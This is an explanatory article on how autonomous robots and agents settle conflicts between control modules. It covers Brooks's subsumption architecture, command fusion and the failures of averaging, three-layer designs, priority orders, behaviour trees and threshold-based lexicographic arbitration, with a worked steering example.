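# Settling Conflicts Between Modules in Autonomous Agents: Priority, Subsumption, Voting and Learned Arbitration

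## When do two modules' actions conflict?

In robotics and software agent design, arbitration is any procedure that turns the proposals of several control modules into the one action the agent takes. A module is a component that maps what it senses to a proposed action or to preferences over actions; much of the literature calls it a behaviour. A command is the action that a module proposes or that the agent finally sends to its motors, such as a steering angle or a wheel speed. Robot builders have worked on arbitration since the mid-1980s. Researchers in animal behaviour started earlier, since an animal that is hungry, thirsty and close to a cliff must respond to all three with the same set of legs.

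A simulated race car shows the usual form of the problem. In *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026) ran two controllers side by side. One steers toward a point a short distance ahead on a precomputed racing line. The other uses a laser scanner to find a gap between obstacles and steers into it. At every control step, each controller issues a steering angle and a speed, but the car can follow only one of each. When a slower car blocks the racing line, the line-follower may keep steering along it while the gap-follower steers around the car, even though neither controller is faulty.

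### Why designers build agents from modules

Older robot designs linked sensing, mapping, planning, plan execution and motor control in a chain. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that such a robot cannot run until every stage exists, and that changing one stage tends to force changes in its neighbours. Brooks instead divided the system by task. One part keeps the robot from hitting things, another makes it wander, another heads for distant places, and each has its own path from sensors to motors. A designer can build and debug the obstacle avoider, run the robot on that alone and add the next part later. Brooks claimed that this approach makes robots more robust and easier to build and test.

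The drawback is that every task can now send its own commands to motors that all the tasks share. O'Reilly (2005), in *Control Arbitration*, a lecture for an MIT robotics course, advises students to develop and test each module in turn, and warns that the difficulty will lie in the interactions between them. Testing a module alone cannot reveal a conflict, because no other module is sending commands to the motors. Separate development makes modules attractive, but it also hides their conflicts until late in the project.

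*Defining the Action Selection Problem* (Tyrrell, 1992) gives a definition that fits both animals and robots. Action selection is choosing the most appropriate action from a set of candidates that are mutually exclusive at the "behavioural final common path", meaning that their demands on the body allow the animal to execute only one at a time. For an animal, the most appropriate action is the one that leaves the most copies of its genes in future generations. A robot has no such single measure unless a designer supplies one, and modules built by different people tend to have their own measures.

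Under this definition, the actions exclude each other, but the needs behind them may not. Much of the subject depends on that difference.

### Compatible commands, compromises and incomposable actions

Two modules' commands do not conflict if the agent can carry out both. The simplest case is two modules that drive different motors. O'Reilly's lecture gives each actuator its own arbiter (a separate component that carries out arbitration), so a module that turns a camera never conflicts with one that turns the wheels. Commands that move the same body can also be compatible. Brooks imagined a robot that hears a train while inspecting railroad ties. Leaving the track becomes far more important than checking the last ten ties, and the robot cannot do both. But it can, and must, keep its balance while it leaves.

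In other pairs, the modules' first choices conflict but a third action would be acceptable to both. Kaminka's lecture slides, *Command and Behavior Fusion*, give the example of an obstacle-avoiding module that can accept any heading from 20 to 160 degrees and rates 90 best, and a goal-seeking module that can accept any heading from −30 to 30 and rates 0 best. If each module reports only its first choice, the two headings are 90 degrees apart and seem incompatible, but both modules can accept any heading between 20 and 30 degrees. Such a heading is a compromise action, meaning one that is acceptable to every module but is no module's first choice. Kaminka objects to simply letting one module override another because this discards the overridden module's acceptable options along with its first choice. Limiting the agent to a few widely spaced actions can also rule out compromises. For example,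 an agent that could steer only in multiples of 45 degrees would have no heading between 20 and 30.

Tyrrell found the same loss in well-known models of animal behaviour, and traced it to a difference between kinds of need. Hunger is prescriptive, meaning that it requires particular actions, such as approaching food and eating it. Avoiding a cliff is proscriptive, meaning that it only rules out moving toward the edge. An animal with food and a cliff nearby can often move closer to the food without moving closer to the cliff. The models of Lorenz, Tinbergen and Maes, and the older "drive" model, cannot produce that choice, because they first pick the most urgent need and then the best action for that need alone. If the cliff is most urgent, the animal heads directly away from it, even when another safe direction offers a fair amount of both food and water. This loss can happen because of the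 two-stage procedure itself, but Tyrrell argued from drawn situations and not from measured runs, so the paper doesn't show how often it matters in practice.

The hardest pairs are incomposable actions, for which no single executable action is acceptable to every module concerned. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions acceptable to two such modules, then A₁ ∩ A₂ = ∅. In an example from Kaminka's slides, a distant goal calls for "fast" and a close obstacle calls for "stop". An intermediate speed may still be too fast to avoid a crash, so Kaminka concludes that the agent must choose between "fast" and "stop".

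Some actions cannot be combined at a given instant but can be taken in turn. O'Reilly's lecture mentions a robot with one module for wandering and another for recharging, and lists taking turns as one remedy. The robot can wander now and recharge in ten minutes, but it must respond immediately to an obstacle one metre ahead. A command also often has several parts that belong together. Kaminka warns that compromises must be on "package deals", since otherwise the agent may take its speed from one module and its heading from another. A sharp turn that is safe at walking pace may not be safe at the speed taken from another module. The acceptable sets should therefore contain whole commands, with speed and steering together.

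Procedures for settling these conflicts fall into two families. Command selection gives one module full control at each moment; the best-known example is subsumption, in which higher layers can override lower ones. Command fusion, which includes voting, combines the commands or preferences of several modules into one action. Scheutz and Andronache, in *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems*, call the two families competitive and cooperative. They note that one set of modules cannot use both at the same time, though an agent may fuse commands in normal operation and let a single module take over in an emergency. They also note that a scheme does not need a separate arbiter, since the connections between modules can determine which one controls the motors.

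### Why averaging fails

Averaging commands, the simplest form of fusion, can turn two safe ones into a crash. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. One module outputs a turn of 30 degrees left, another outputs 30 degrees right, and either turn would clear it. The average is zero degrees, so the agent keeps going straight and hits the obstacle.

The fault lies in the shape of the set of safe angles. Say that the vehicle clears the obstacle if it turns by at least 15 degrees either way. The safe angles then form two separate ranges, one from −15 leftward and one from +15 rightward, with a gap between them. An average of two numbers always lies between the two. If both come from one unbroken range, their average stays in that range. If they come from opposite sides of a gap, nothing keeps the average out of it. (In mathematical terms, averaging is safe when the set of safe commands is convex,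 and this one is not.)

Unequal weights help less than one might hope. Give the right-turning command a weight α between 0 and 1 and the left-turning command the rest:

steering angle = (1 − α)(−30) + α(30) = 60α − 30

The blend clears the obstacle only if α is at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, which means it must come close to choosing one side. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's arbiter has this form, with a learned α that applies to both steering and speed, and they smooth α over time to prevent abrupt switching. Smoothing can be dangerous when the two commands point to opposite sides of an obstacle, because a gradual change from one to the other passes through the unsafe values between 1/4 and 3/4. A separate monitor stops the car when the clearance ahead falls too low, which may prevent a collision but does not get the car past the obstacle.

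Scheutz and Andronache illustrate the same failure on a grid. An agent is trying to reach an item partly surrounded by obstacles. It can move down or left, but the two moves add up to a diagonal step, which is blocked. Their drawing also shows the reverse case, where an agent can reach the item with a diagonal step but not with any sequence of its basic moves, so a rule against combining commands would prevent it from reaching the item.

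Averaging can fail even when each module's acceptable headings form one unbroken range, as in Kaminka's example. There the modules' favourite headings are 90 and 0 degrees, and their mean is 45 degrees, which the goal-seeking module cannot accept. Both modules could have accepted a heading between 20 and 30 degrees, but averaging misses it because it uses only the favourites and ignores the acceptable ranges.

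Averaging can choose a poor direction even when a controller rates every direction rather than combining just two preferred ones. *A Fuzzy Logic Based Robot Navigation System* (Yen and Pfluger, 1992) describes a controller that rates how desired and how allowed each direction is, and keeps the smaller of the two values. A standard method for choosing one direction from these values is to take the centre of mass of the whole curve. When the good directions form two separate groups, the centre of mass can fall between them, at a direction that does not rate well on both measures. Yen and Pfluger instead divide the curve into regions and average only within the largest. This avoids the gap, although the largest region may not contain the best direction. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes an arbiter that selects among possible actions by the modules' votes, "without the need to average commands".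 Modules' preferences can therefore be combined without this failure, which comes from averaging commands.

### A steering example

The schemes can be compared on one small example. A vehicle can steer at −20, −10, 0, +10 or +20 degrees, where negative means left. Its Goal module steers toward a destination ahead and to the right, and its Avoid module steers clear of obstacles. One obstacle lies ahead and extends slightly to the right. Each module gives every steering angle a value between −1 and 1, and an angle is acceptable to a module if its value is 0.5 or more. In the open case, the vehicle has free space on both sides of the obstacle. In the wall case, a wall on the right makes the sharpest right turn as bad as hitting the obstacle.

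| Steering angle (degrees) | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, both cases | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Avoid, open case | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Avoid, wall case | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the open case, Goal's first choice is +10 and Avoid's is −20, so they clash. Goal can accept 0, +10 and +20. Avoid can accept −20 and +20, the two ends of the menu, with the obstacle between them. Only +20 is in both sets, and it is a compromise action because neither module ranks it first. In the wall case, Avoid can accept only −20, which Goal values at −0.5. The sets now have no action in common, so the actions are incomposable.

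Whether two actions are incomposable depends partly on where the designer sets the threshold for an acceptable action, which is 0.5 here. In the open case, +20 is acceptable to both modules at any threshold up to 0.6, but at 0.7 the same values would make the actions incomposable. In the wall case, the threshold would have to drop to 0 before any option (−10) was acceptable to both. The example also assumes that both modules score actions on the same scale, so that Goal's 0.7 and Avoid's 0.6 are comparable. Modules from separate designers may not share a scale.

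### What a good scheme has to achieve

Safety is the most urgent demand. Tyrrell observes that an animal may die if it ignores a predator for a moment, but usually comes to no immediate harm if it delays a meal. A protective module must therefore be able to affect the command at once, even when the sensors are unreliable. Brooks points out that every sensor has some error and that different sensors often give inconsistent readings.

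An agent can easily stay safe by standing still, so an arbitration scheme must also allow progress on every goal. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel reward their arbiter for progress along the track, partly to keep the car from staying behind a slower one. Less urgent needs are at greater risk of neglect than urgent ones. Grooming, in Tyrrell's list, is never crucial at any particular moment, but the need keeps recurring, and an agent that always serves the most urgent need might never groom.

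To make progress, an agent must in turn persist with an action. An agent that turns toward the charger, then back toward the goal, then toward the charger again reaches neither. This rapid switching of control is called chattering, or thrashing in O'Reilly's lecture, and noise makes it worse. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel warn that rules which switch modules at a fixed distance threshold can oscillate when laser readings are noisy or late. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024) applies a similar standard to a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. It credits the model with keeping up an action once selected and preventing the losing options from being even partly expressed. Such suppression would prevent the averaging crash. If applied without exception, it could also exclude the compromise at +20 in the open case, whose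 appeal comes from both modules.

An agent has to balance reacting quickly against persisting with earlier choices. The race car's arbiter issues a command 30 times a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each decision, but a fast computation is of little use if the agent then sticks to an outdated choice. Bryson's *Action Selection, Control State and Reactive, Behavior-Based AI* (1996) states that keeping a record of past decisions makes an agent's behaviour more coherent but less reactive, because not every module is active at any one time.

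A designer should be able to add a module without rebuilding the others, since that is most of the reason for having modules. Brooks planned to add new layers on top of working ones without changing them. Yen and Pfluger criticized an earlier command-combining network because adding a sensor meant reconfiguring every module, including those with no direct link to the sensor.

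## How does the subsumption architecture settle conflicts?

Subsumption settles a conflict on the wire that carries the disputed command, without a separate arbiter to compare the competing commands. A module in one layer can replace or block a signal inside another layer, and the designer decides in advance which wires allow this.

### Layers built from small machines

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* starts from eight levels of competence, each an informal description of what the robot should be able to do in any surroundings it meets. Levels 0 to 2 are avoiding contact with objects, wandering and heading for distant places. Later levels include map-building and planning, up to level 7, where the robot reasons about how objects behave. Each level includes the ones below it, so an exploring robot must still avoid contact. By 1986 Brooks had built levels 0 and 1 and part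 of level 2.

A layer is the set of modules that raises the robot from one level to the next. Layer 1 can read signals inside the finished layer 0 and inject its own there, without any change to layer 0. Layer 0 keeps running and receives no information about layer 1.

Each module is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states. Depending on its state, a module sends a message, stores a value, branches on a test, or waits for a message or for a delay to end. Sixteen states were more than enough for every module Brooks had written. The modules run at their own pace, share no memory and communicate only along wires. Each input has a buffer that holds one message. A new message overwrites the old one even if the module has not read it, and modules don't acknowledge what they receive, so messages often get lost. This does little harm to steering, where a command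 based on the latest sonar reading is more useful than older ones. But no particular command is guaranteed to arrive.

### Suppression and inhibition

Suppression acts at a module's input. A message on a suppressing wire takes the place of the usual input, and for a set time afterwards the module receives nothing from its usual source. Inhibition acts at a module's output. A message on an inhibiting wire blocks that output for a set time and puts nothing in its place. Brooks illustrates suppression with one line of code:

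`(defwire 1 (avoid command) ((suppress (turn command) 20.0)))`

This line runs a wire from Avoid, a layer 1 module, to the command input of Turn, the layer 0 module that rotates the robot. When Avoid sends a command, Turn receives it. For the next 20 seconds Turn receives nothing from its usual source, a layer 0 module called Runaway. (Brooks gives no unit for the 20.0, but the code for a ten-second delay elsewhere in the system reads 10.0.)

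The time constant determines how long the lower module loses access to the motors. In the 1985 memo version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, the equivalent wire has a constant of 1.5 seconds. Avoid sends a command only after it receives a new heading, and a layer 1 module supplies one about every ten seconds, so Runaway's commands can get through for about 8.5 seconds in every ten. With a constant of 20 seconds, each new command from Avoid would arrive before the previous suppression ended, and Runaway would be blocked for as long as Avoid kept sending.

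A long time constant is also a risk if the higher module breaks down, since its last message would block the lower module for the whole period. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version, based on work by Jonathan Connell, that cut the period to two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the laboratory's robots. A higher module must then send messages continuously to stay in control, and when it stops, the lower module regains control of the wire almost at once.

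Several wires can suppress the same input. The 1986 design combines them with a logical OR, so a message on any of them replaces messages from the usual source. The OR doesn't rank the suppressing modules, so a designer who attaches two of them to one input must find another way to keep them from clashing.

### One conflict, step by step

Brooks later called this first robot Allen. With layers 0 and 1 in place, its network contains these modules:

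| Module | Layer | What it produces | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 0 | A map of nearby obstacles | Collide, Feelforce |
| Feelforce | 0 | One repulsive force, summed over all obstacles | Runaway, Avoid |
| Runaway | 0 | A command to move away, if the force is large | Turn |
| Collide | 0 | A halt signal, if something is dead ahead | Forward |
| Wander | 1 | A random heading about every ten seconds | Avoid |
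| Avoid | 1 | Wander's heading, adjusted for obstacles | Turn, suppressing Runaway |
| Turn | 0 | A rotation in place, then the heading | Motors, Forward |
| Forward | 0 | A movement straight ahead | Motors |

Suppose a desk is to the robot's north-east and Wander sends a heading due north. Feelforce treats every obstacle as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls off as the square of the distance. The desk's push points south-west, and if it is strong enough, Runaway sends Turn a command to move south-west.

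Avoid receives the same force, and treats Wander's heading as a pull in the desired direction. It adds the two:

F = h + Σ rᵢ

Here h is the pull of the heading and rᵢ is the push from obstacle i. If the pull is stronger than the push, F points somewhat west of north. Avoid sends Turn a command to turn in that direction, provided F exceeds a threshold that filters out trivial movements.

Two commands are now going to the same input, one for south-west and one for a little west of north. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's, so Turn receives only the northerly one. Turn rotates the robot, passes the heading to Forward and then ignores all further commands until the movement ends. If a person steps in front of the robot while it is moving, Collide sends a halt signal and Forward stops the robot. No wire from layer 1 reaches the halt input, so Avoid cannot prevent the stop.

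Avoid overrides Runaway, but the measurement behind Runaway's command still affects where the robot goes, because Avoid has already added the repulsive force from the desk to its own calculation. Allen therefore uses both families of arbitration. Avoid fuses a heading with the repulsive force, and the wire into Turn selects between the commands from Avoid and Runaway.

### Is the lowest layer the top priority?

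The subsumption architecture sets priority separately for each wire, so a layer can be overridden on one wire but not on another. On the wire into Turn, any command from Avoid replaces the one from Runaway, which belongs to layer 0, the lowest layer. On the halt wire, layer 0 is the only sender, so its signal always gets through. Summaries of subsumption often give layer 0 the highest priority because it prevents collisions, but this is incorrect for the wire into Turn.

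Tom and Jerry, two toy cars from the same laboratory, have a third layer that steers toward moving objects and suppresses wandering while it does so. Their lowest layer stops the car when something in front is too close. As Brooks describes it, the car chases its target but stays back a little, although neither behaviour receives information about the other.

The halt signal gets through only because of how the designer wired the robot. In the 1985 memo, layer 2 includes a module called Straighten, which turns the robot to its final orientation at a goal and inhibits Collide's halt signal for 2.5 seconds. This prevents a passing obstacle from triggering a needless halt during the turn, when the robot is turning in place and can't drive into anything. Another module, Grabber, stops the robot and blocks Runaway for two seconds so that layer 2 can take over. Brooks acknowledges that the robot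 cannot avoid approaching objects during those two seconds. Neither module appears in the 1986 network, but a designer who wants a protective reflex to keep working must check every wire that later layers attach to it.

Subsumption also cannot choose a compromise, because each module sends only its first choice and the wire passes one of them. The steering example from the previous section shows this. (Its Avoid module rates angles only by the obstacle, so it corresponds to Brooks's Runaway, not his Avoid.) If Goal suppresses Avoid, the vehicle steers at +10, straight at the obstacle, and a halt reflex would leave it safe but stuck. If Avoid suppresses Goal, the vehicle steers at −20 in both cases. In the wall case, that is the only angle Avoid can accept. In the open case, it takes the vehicle away from its destination, even though +20 was acceptable to both modules.

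Brooks would usually solve this by feeding the obstacle data into the higher module and having it compute a new command, as Allen's Avoid module does. Whether the vehicle then found +20 would depend on how that module calculated the command. Adding vectors could easily miss +20, for the same reason that averaging does.

### Tests on a simulated and a real robot

Brooks first tested the layers in a deliberately imperfect simulation. Each turn and forward movement had a random error of up to 5 percent, and the sonar beams were noisy and could bounce off several walls. With layers 0 and 1, the robot wandered around a cluttered floor plan without hitting anything. With layer 2 added, it followed two corridors that the experimenter had specified and steered around a square obstacle on the way. It reached its goals only approximately, then went back to wandering.

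The physical robot was about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall, with a ring of twelve sonars and most of its computing done on a separate machine. It wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours. Brooks reports no collisions with fixed or moving obstacles, but adds that the moving obstacles deliberately moved slowly. With layer 0 alone, the robot settled in an open space and stayed until something approached, and two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. With layer 1, it set off in a random direction every few seconds, and often overshot and triggered Runaway. With layer 2, it detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached the place it had originally chosen.

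In one recurring failure, a sonar error led the robot to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. As the robot approached, the push from the wall grew until it nearly cancelled the pull of the goal. F then fell below Avoid's threshold, so Avoid sent no command and the robot stood still. The fault was in the addition inside Avoid, not in suppression. Adding two sensible influences cancelled them out, much as averaging does with opposite turns.

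A layer 2 module called Whenlook, which monitors whether the robot is busy, ended the standstill. After the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits wandering, resets the path planner and starts a search for another corridor. The robot gets moving again because it gives up its goal. To find a way around the wall, it would need a method for escaping such balance points (local minima).

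These tests show that the wiring works on a real robot with poor sensors, which was an achievement in 1986. They are much weaker evidence of how well it works, because Brooks gives no number of runs and no comparison with another controller, and a few hours among considerate colleagues is a mild test of collision avoidance.

### Objections to wiring by hand

In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat credits subsumption with dramatic early success in collision-free navigation but argues that it then reached its limits. The high point was Herbert, a robot that Connell programmed to find empty soda cans in offices and bring them back. Gat knew of no record of Herbert completing a retrieval without a fault, and of no later subsumption robot that matched its abilities. By contrast, Tooth and Rocky III, two robots whose higher layers advised lower ones instead of overriding them, fetched small objects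 in many dozens of trials without failing. Gat acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because Herbert had the harder job and located its cans by vision.

Gat suspects that subsumption lacks ways to manage complexity, and quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who published their experiments with the architecture in 1991. Their main complaint was that it isn't modular enough. Because higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, a designer cannot develop the layers independently, and a small change to a lower layer can mean redesigning the whole controller.

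For example, in the 1985 version of Brooks's paper, a memo, a single module called Motor drove the robot. In the 1986 version, Brooks had split Motor into Turn and Forward, so the wire from Avoid needed a new destination and a new time constant, although Avoid's job was the same. Brooks also expressed some unease in the memo about a status output on Motor that only layer 2 used. Layer 0 could stay unaltered partly because he had already provided for a later layer.

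Brooks's claim, however, was about adding layers, and the evidence for that is better. He reports that every new ability of Genghis, a six-legged walking robot, was added to the network without deleting anything or changing what already worked. Both accounts can be right, because a finished layer may be easy to build on but hard to change once other layers depend on its wires.

Another objection is that the designer must foresee every conflict and settle it by hand. Brooks concedes much of this in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*. He says the 1986 design has an "almost fixed priority scheme", and reports the criticism that its programming language never mentions priorities explicitly. He also says that no analytic tools exist for predicting which conflicts will arise when a designer combines behaviours. A reader can work out from a one-page diagram of Allen which modules override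 which, but in a large network this information is scattered over hundreds of wires. *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* says more generally that priorities among interacting modules are hard to specify without sequential or hierarchical control, but warns that an agent with central control may overlook dangers.

Hartley and Pipitone added that a low level should sometimes override a higher one. Collide already does this, but only because it has its own wire. A low-level module that shares a command wire with a higher one gets control only when the higher one stops sending. Circumstances can therefore change which module is in control only by affecting whether each module sends messages. If a low battery should reverse the order of two modules, the designer has to build that exception into one of them or add another wire.

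Gat also points out that nothing in the architecture enforces or even supports the layering. The code in the 1985 memo confirms this, since the layer label on a module or wire only determines whether the system loads it. The language has no rule that suppressing wires must run from higher layers to lower ones, so a designer could let a layer 0 module suppress one in layer 2. That freedom would allow the reversals that Hartley and Pipitone wanted, but a module's layer would then no longer indicate which modules it can overrule.

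### Brooks's replies and the robot Attila

Brooks had answered some of these complaints by 1990, since audiences at his talks often raised them. Some critics said such systems were almost impossible to debug. He replied that debugging had not been very difficult, because anyone watching the robot can see at a glance how it is interacting with the world. Watching will show that a robot is stuck or dithering, but in a large network it may not show which wire is responsible. Others doubted that the approach would scale up. He answered that researchers on symbolic AI also work step by step, and that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants don't play chess. These are fair reasons to pursue the research, but they don't show that the approach will scale, and Brooks himself listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem.

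His technical answer to the modularity complaint was a new programming language, the Behavior Language. It groups state machines into larger units, which can suppress and inhibit each other's messages but cannot access each other's internal wires. The language compiles into ordinary subsumption programs with fixed priorities, so the fixed order remains but is hidden from the programmer.

Attila, a six-legged robot meant as a prototype planetary explorer, needed a more flexible method. It had 23 actuators and 150 sensors, and several of its behaviours competed for the same legs. One righted the robot after a fall, another made it stand up and a third kept its body parallel to the ground. In Allen, all modules were always active and conflicts between their commands were settled on the wires. Brooks's *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* describes how Attila instead switched whole behaviours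 on and off, using a scheme modelled on animal hormones.

In this scheme, any process on the robot can excite a "condition", a shared number between 0 and 15 with a label such as "panic". By default the number decays by one-twelfth of a unit per second, so a fully excited condition takes three minutes to fade. Quantities called releasers, which act as hormones, depend on the current conditions and raise or lower the activation level of each behaviour. A behaviour becomes active when its level passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some of its processes stop and others keep running with their outputs blocked.

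This gives the robot a memory of its recent circumstances. After walking over rough ground, for example, Attila responds more fearfully, in Brooks's term, to a touch on its whisker. The slow decay also damps the response to rapid changes, and the programmer can make a behaviour switch off at a different level from the one that switched it on. Both features should reduce chattering, but Brooks reports no measurements of it. When he described the scheme, Attila had only behaviours for basic survival and walking. He expected the number of conditions and releasers to stay small, because their interactions would otherwise become unwieldy. He also thought higher-level behaviours might need another form of arbitration.

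Ferrell's *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators* describes a larger subsumption-based controller for a closely related robot, the six-legged Hannibal. The controller runs about 1,500 processes at once, and its three levels handle hardware, walking on flat ground and walking on rough terrain. In tests on the robot itself, Hannibal crossed varied terrain and kept working through many kinds of sensor and actuator failure. Subsumption can evidently grow far beyond a dozen small processes. But Ferrell kept the complexity under control by dividing the work evenly among the legs, which exchange messages to coordinate, and all the processes serve the single task of walking. Hannibal is therefore weaker evidence about robots whose modules pursue unrelated goals.

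### The three-layer alternative

Around 1990, at least three groups, including Gat's and Connell's, kept fast reactive behaviours but gave the choice between them to a separate component. In Gat's terms, a controller runs feedback loops such as wall-following, a sequencer selects which loops are active and supplies their settings, and a deliberator does slow work such as planning. The sequencer keeps a record of what the robot has already tried, so it can respond differently when the same situation recurs. Behaviours from different stages of a task rarely send conflicting commands to the motors, because the sequencer doesn't activate them together.

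Gat says that behaviours in the controller should "fail cognizantly", meaning they should detect their own failures so that the sequencer can react. In Allen, the whenlook module did something similar by detecting when the robot was idle, but Brooks had to add it as an extra module with its own inhibiting and resetting wires.

Gat's robot Alfred was built on this plan. Its controller turns the robot away from an obstacle that is only on the left or only on the right. If the obstacle is directly in front, the controller has no basis for choosing a side and doesn't turn. A routine in the sequencer then swings the robot from side to side, through wider and wider angles, until it can move forward. At a robot contest in 1993, Alfred came second in an event that involved escaping from a furnished office, and was the only robot to complete another in which it had to search a maze and make a delivery.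 One person wrote all the contest code in three days. The contest was not a controlled comparison with subsumption, but the short programming time suggests that this division of labour makes a controller easier to write.

Conflicts still arise inside the controller in the three-layer design. The robot Alfred had to decide at every moment whether to back up, stop, slow down or speed up. Gat settled this with a fixed list of rules that ran constantly. The rules gave priority to a collision, then to a nearby obstacle, then to one further off, and the robot could gradually speed up only if none of these conditions held.

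## What does a priority order guarantee, and what does it cost?

Alfred's rules for backing up, stopping and slowing down form a priority order, a ranking in which higher modules overrule lower ones when they conflict. Each module also needs a trigger, a condition that is true when the module has something to do. In each control cycle, the agent carries out only the command of the highest-ranked module whose trigger is true. Subsumption sets priorities wire by wire instead of in a single list.

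### One control cycle, written three ways

The plainest form is an ordered list of rules. For the steering example it could read:

1. If an obstacle is close ahead, send Avoid's command.
2. If the vehicle has not reached its destination, send Goal's command.
3. Otherwise, stop.

The agent reads its sensors and tests the first condition. If it is true, the agent steers at Avoid's angle and skips the other two rules. If it is false, the agent tests the second condition, and so on. Each cycle starts again with the first condition, so Avoid regains control soon after an obstacle appears.

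Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, gave such lists a more exact form in 1994. A teleo-reactive program that drives a robot to a chosen place has three rules:

1. At the destination: do nothing.
2. Facing the destination: move.
3. Always: rotate.

If the robot faces the wrong way, only the last condition is true, so it rotates until a higher condition becomes true, then starts to move. If something knocks it off course, it rotates again. Nilsson asks that each action normally bring about a condition higher in the list, and that at least one condition always be true. A program with both properties reaches its goal if no sensing or execution errors occur.

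Here, a higher rule is closer to the goal rather than more urgent, and all the rules serve one purpose. Nilsson left open what an agent should do when several ranked goals contradict each other, as Goal and Avoid do.

Behaviour trees, which spread from computer games to robotics, express priority with a fallback node. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, describe how these trees run. The root repeatedly sends a signal called a tick, and a module that receives a tick returns Success, Failure or Running. The fallback node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that returns Success or Running. With two children A and B, the tree therefore selects B if A returns Failure, and A otherwise.

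A designer can rank Avoid above Goal by making the fallback node's left child a short sequence that first tests whether an obstacle is close and then runs Avoid. If an obstacle is close, Avoid returns Running, the fallback node stops there, and Goal receives no tick. If the way is clear, the test fails, the sequence returns Failure, and the fallback node ticks Goal. If the designer left out the test and had Avoid return Success whenever the way was clear, the fallback node would stop there and the vehicle would never head for its destination.

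### What the top rank guarantees

When the top module's trigger is true, no other module can overrule it, because the agent checks triggers from the top of the list and stops at the first true one. This holds no matter how many modules the designer adds further down or how strongly they favour another action. The modules don't need to score actions on the same scale, since the agent never compares their scores. The second module has the same protection only while the top one is inactive, and the protection weakens with each step down the list.

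A priority order guarantees which module has control, but not a good result. If the sensors miss an obstacle, Avoid's trigger stays false and Goal steers the vehicle into it.

A module can also handle its own concern correctly and still cause a failure. In *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020) designed a controller for a solar-powered drone that had to photograph a target. The controller checked the weather first. In wind or a storm, it ran a module that either landed the drone or climbed to a safe height. It checked the battery only in calm weather, and landed if the charge was low. Verification software found a sequence of events that broke the requirements. In windy weather with a low battery, the drone climbed and then ran out of power in the air. Landing would have satisfied both concerns, but the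 controller never reached the battery check.

A ranking also doesn't settle conflicts between modules of equal rank. Dovier, Formisano and Pontelli (2011), in *Autonomous Agents Coordination*, give an example in which three planning agents try to set the same variable to 1, 2 and 3. Two share the highest rank and the third ranks lower. Priority removes the third agent's action but leaves the other two in conflict. A supervisor can then pick one by another criterion, such as alphabetical order, or each agent can follow a reaction declared in advance. In the example, one agent tries again two steps later and the other gives up the action, so neither acts at that moment. Nilsson uses a fixed tie-breaking rule, which turns the partial ranking into a complete one. This always produces an answer, but it ranks tied modules without a decision about which one matters more.

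### Letting the lower module choose among acceptable actions

In the steering example, strict priority for Avoid gives −20 in both cases, as suppression did, and so misses the compromise at +20. This happens because the agent ranks commands when it could rank requirements.

A lexicographic rule compares actions by the most important module's values and uses the next module's values only to break ties. Without further changes, this gives the same result as strict priority. The Avoid module assigns 0.9 to −20 and 0.6 to +20, so there is no tie and Goal's values are not used.

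A threshold creates ties. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define a version in which the designer gives every objective except the last a level beyond which improvement brings no benefit. Applied to one steering decision, with A(a) as Avoid's value for action a and τ as its threshold, the agent first maximizes

min(A(a), τ)

and then picks, among the actions that tie, the one Goal values most. With τ = 0.5, Avoid's values in the open case become 0.5, 0.3, −1, −1 and 0.5. The two ends of the menu tie, Goal prefers +20 to −20, and the vehicle steers at +20. In the wall case only −20 reaches the threshold, so Goal must yield. If no action reached the threshold, the formula would select the one Avoid rates highest, and the rule would again act as strict priority.

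| Rule | Open case | Wall case |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid overrules Goal | −20 | −20 |
| Goal overrules Avoid | +10, hits the obstacle | +10, hits the obstacle |
| Avoid's threshold 0.5, then Goal chooses | +20 | −20 |
| Avoid's threshold 0.7, then Goal chooses | −20 | −20 |
| Avoid's threshold 0.3, then Goal chooses | +20 | −10 |
| Goal's threshold 0.5, then Avoid chooses | +20 | Any of 0, +10, +20; all crash |

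The order of the modules makes no difference in the open case, where a compromise exists. In the wall case, it determines whether the vehicle misses its destination or crashes. The threshold also matters, since at 0.3 the vehicle in the wall case passes closer to the obstacle to satisfy Goal. The thresholds can be in different units, which helps when objectives are as different as money, time and carbon emissions. But someone still has to choose each threshold, and the rule doesn't work if a module reports only its preferred command.

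Tercan and Prabhu contrast a threshold, such as "I need to get there in 30 minutes", with a slack, which is measured from the best achievable result, such as "at most 20 percent slower than the fastest route". A slack always leaves at least one action, because the best one qualifies. But when even the best action is poor, a slack still admits it, while a threshold shows that no action is good enough.

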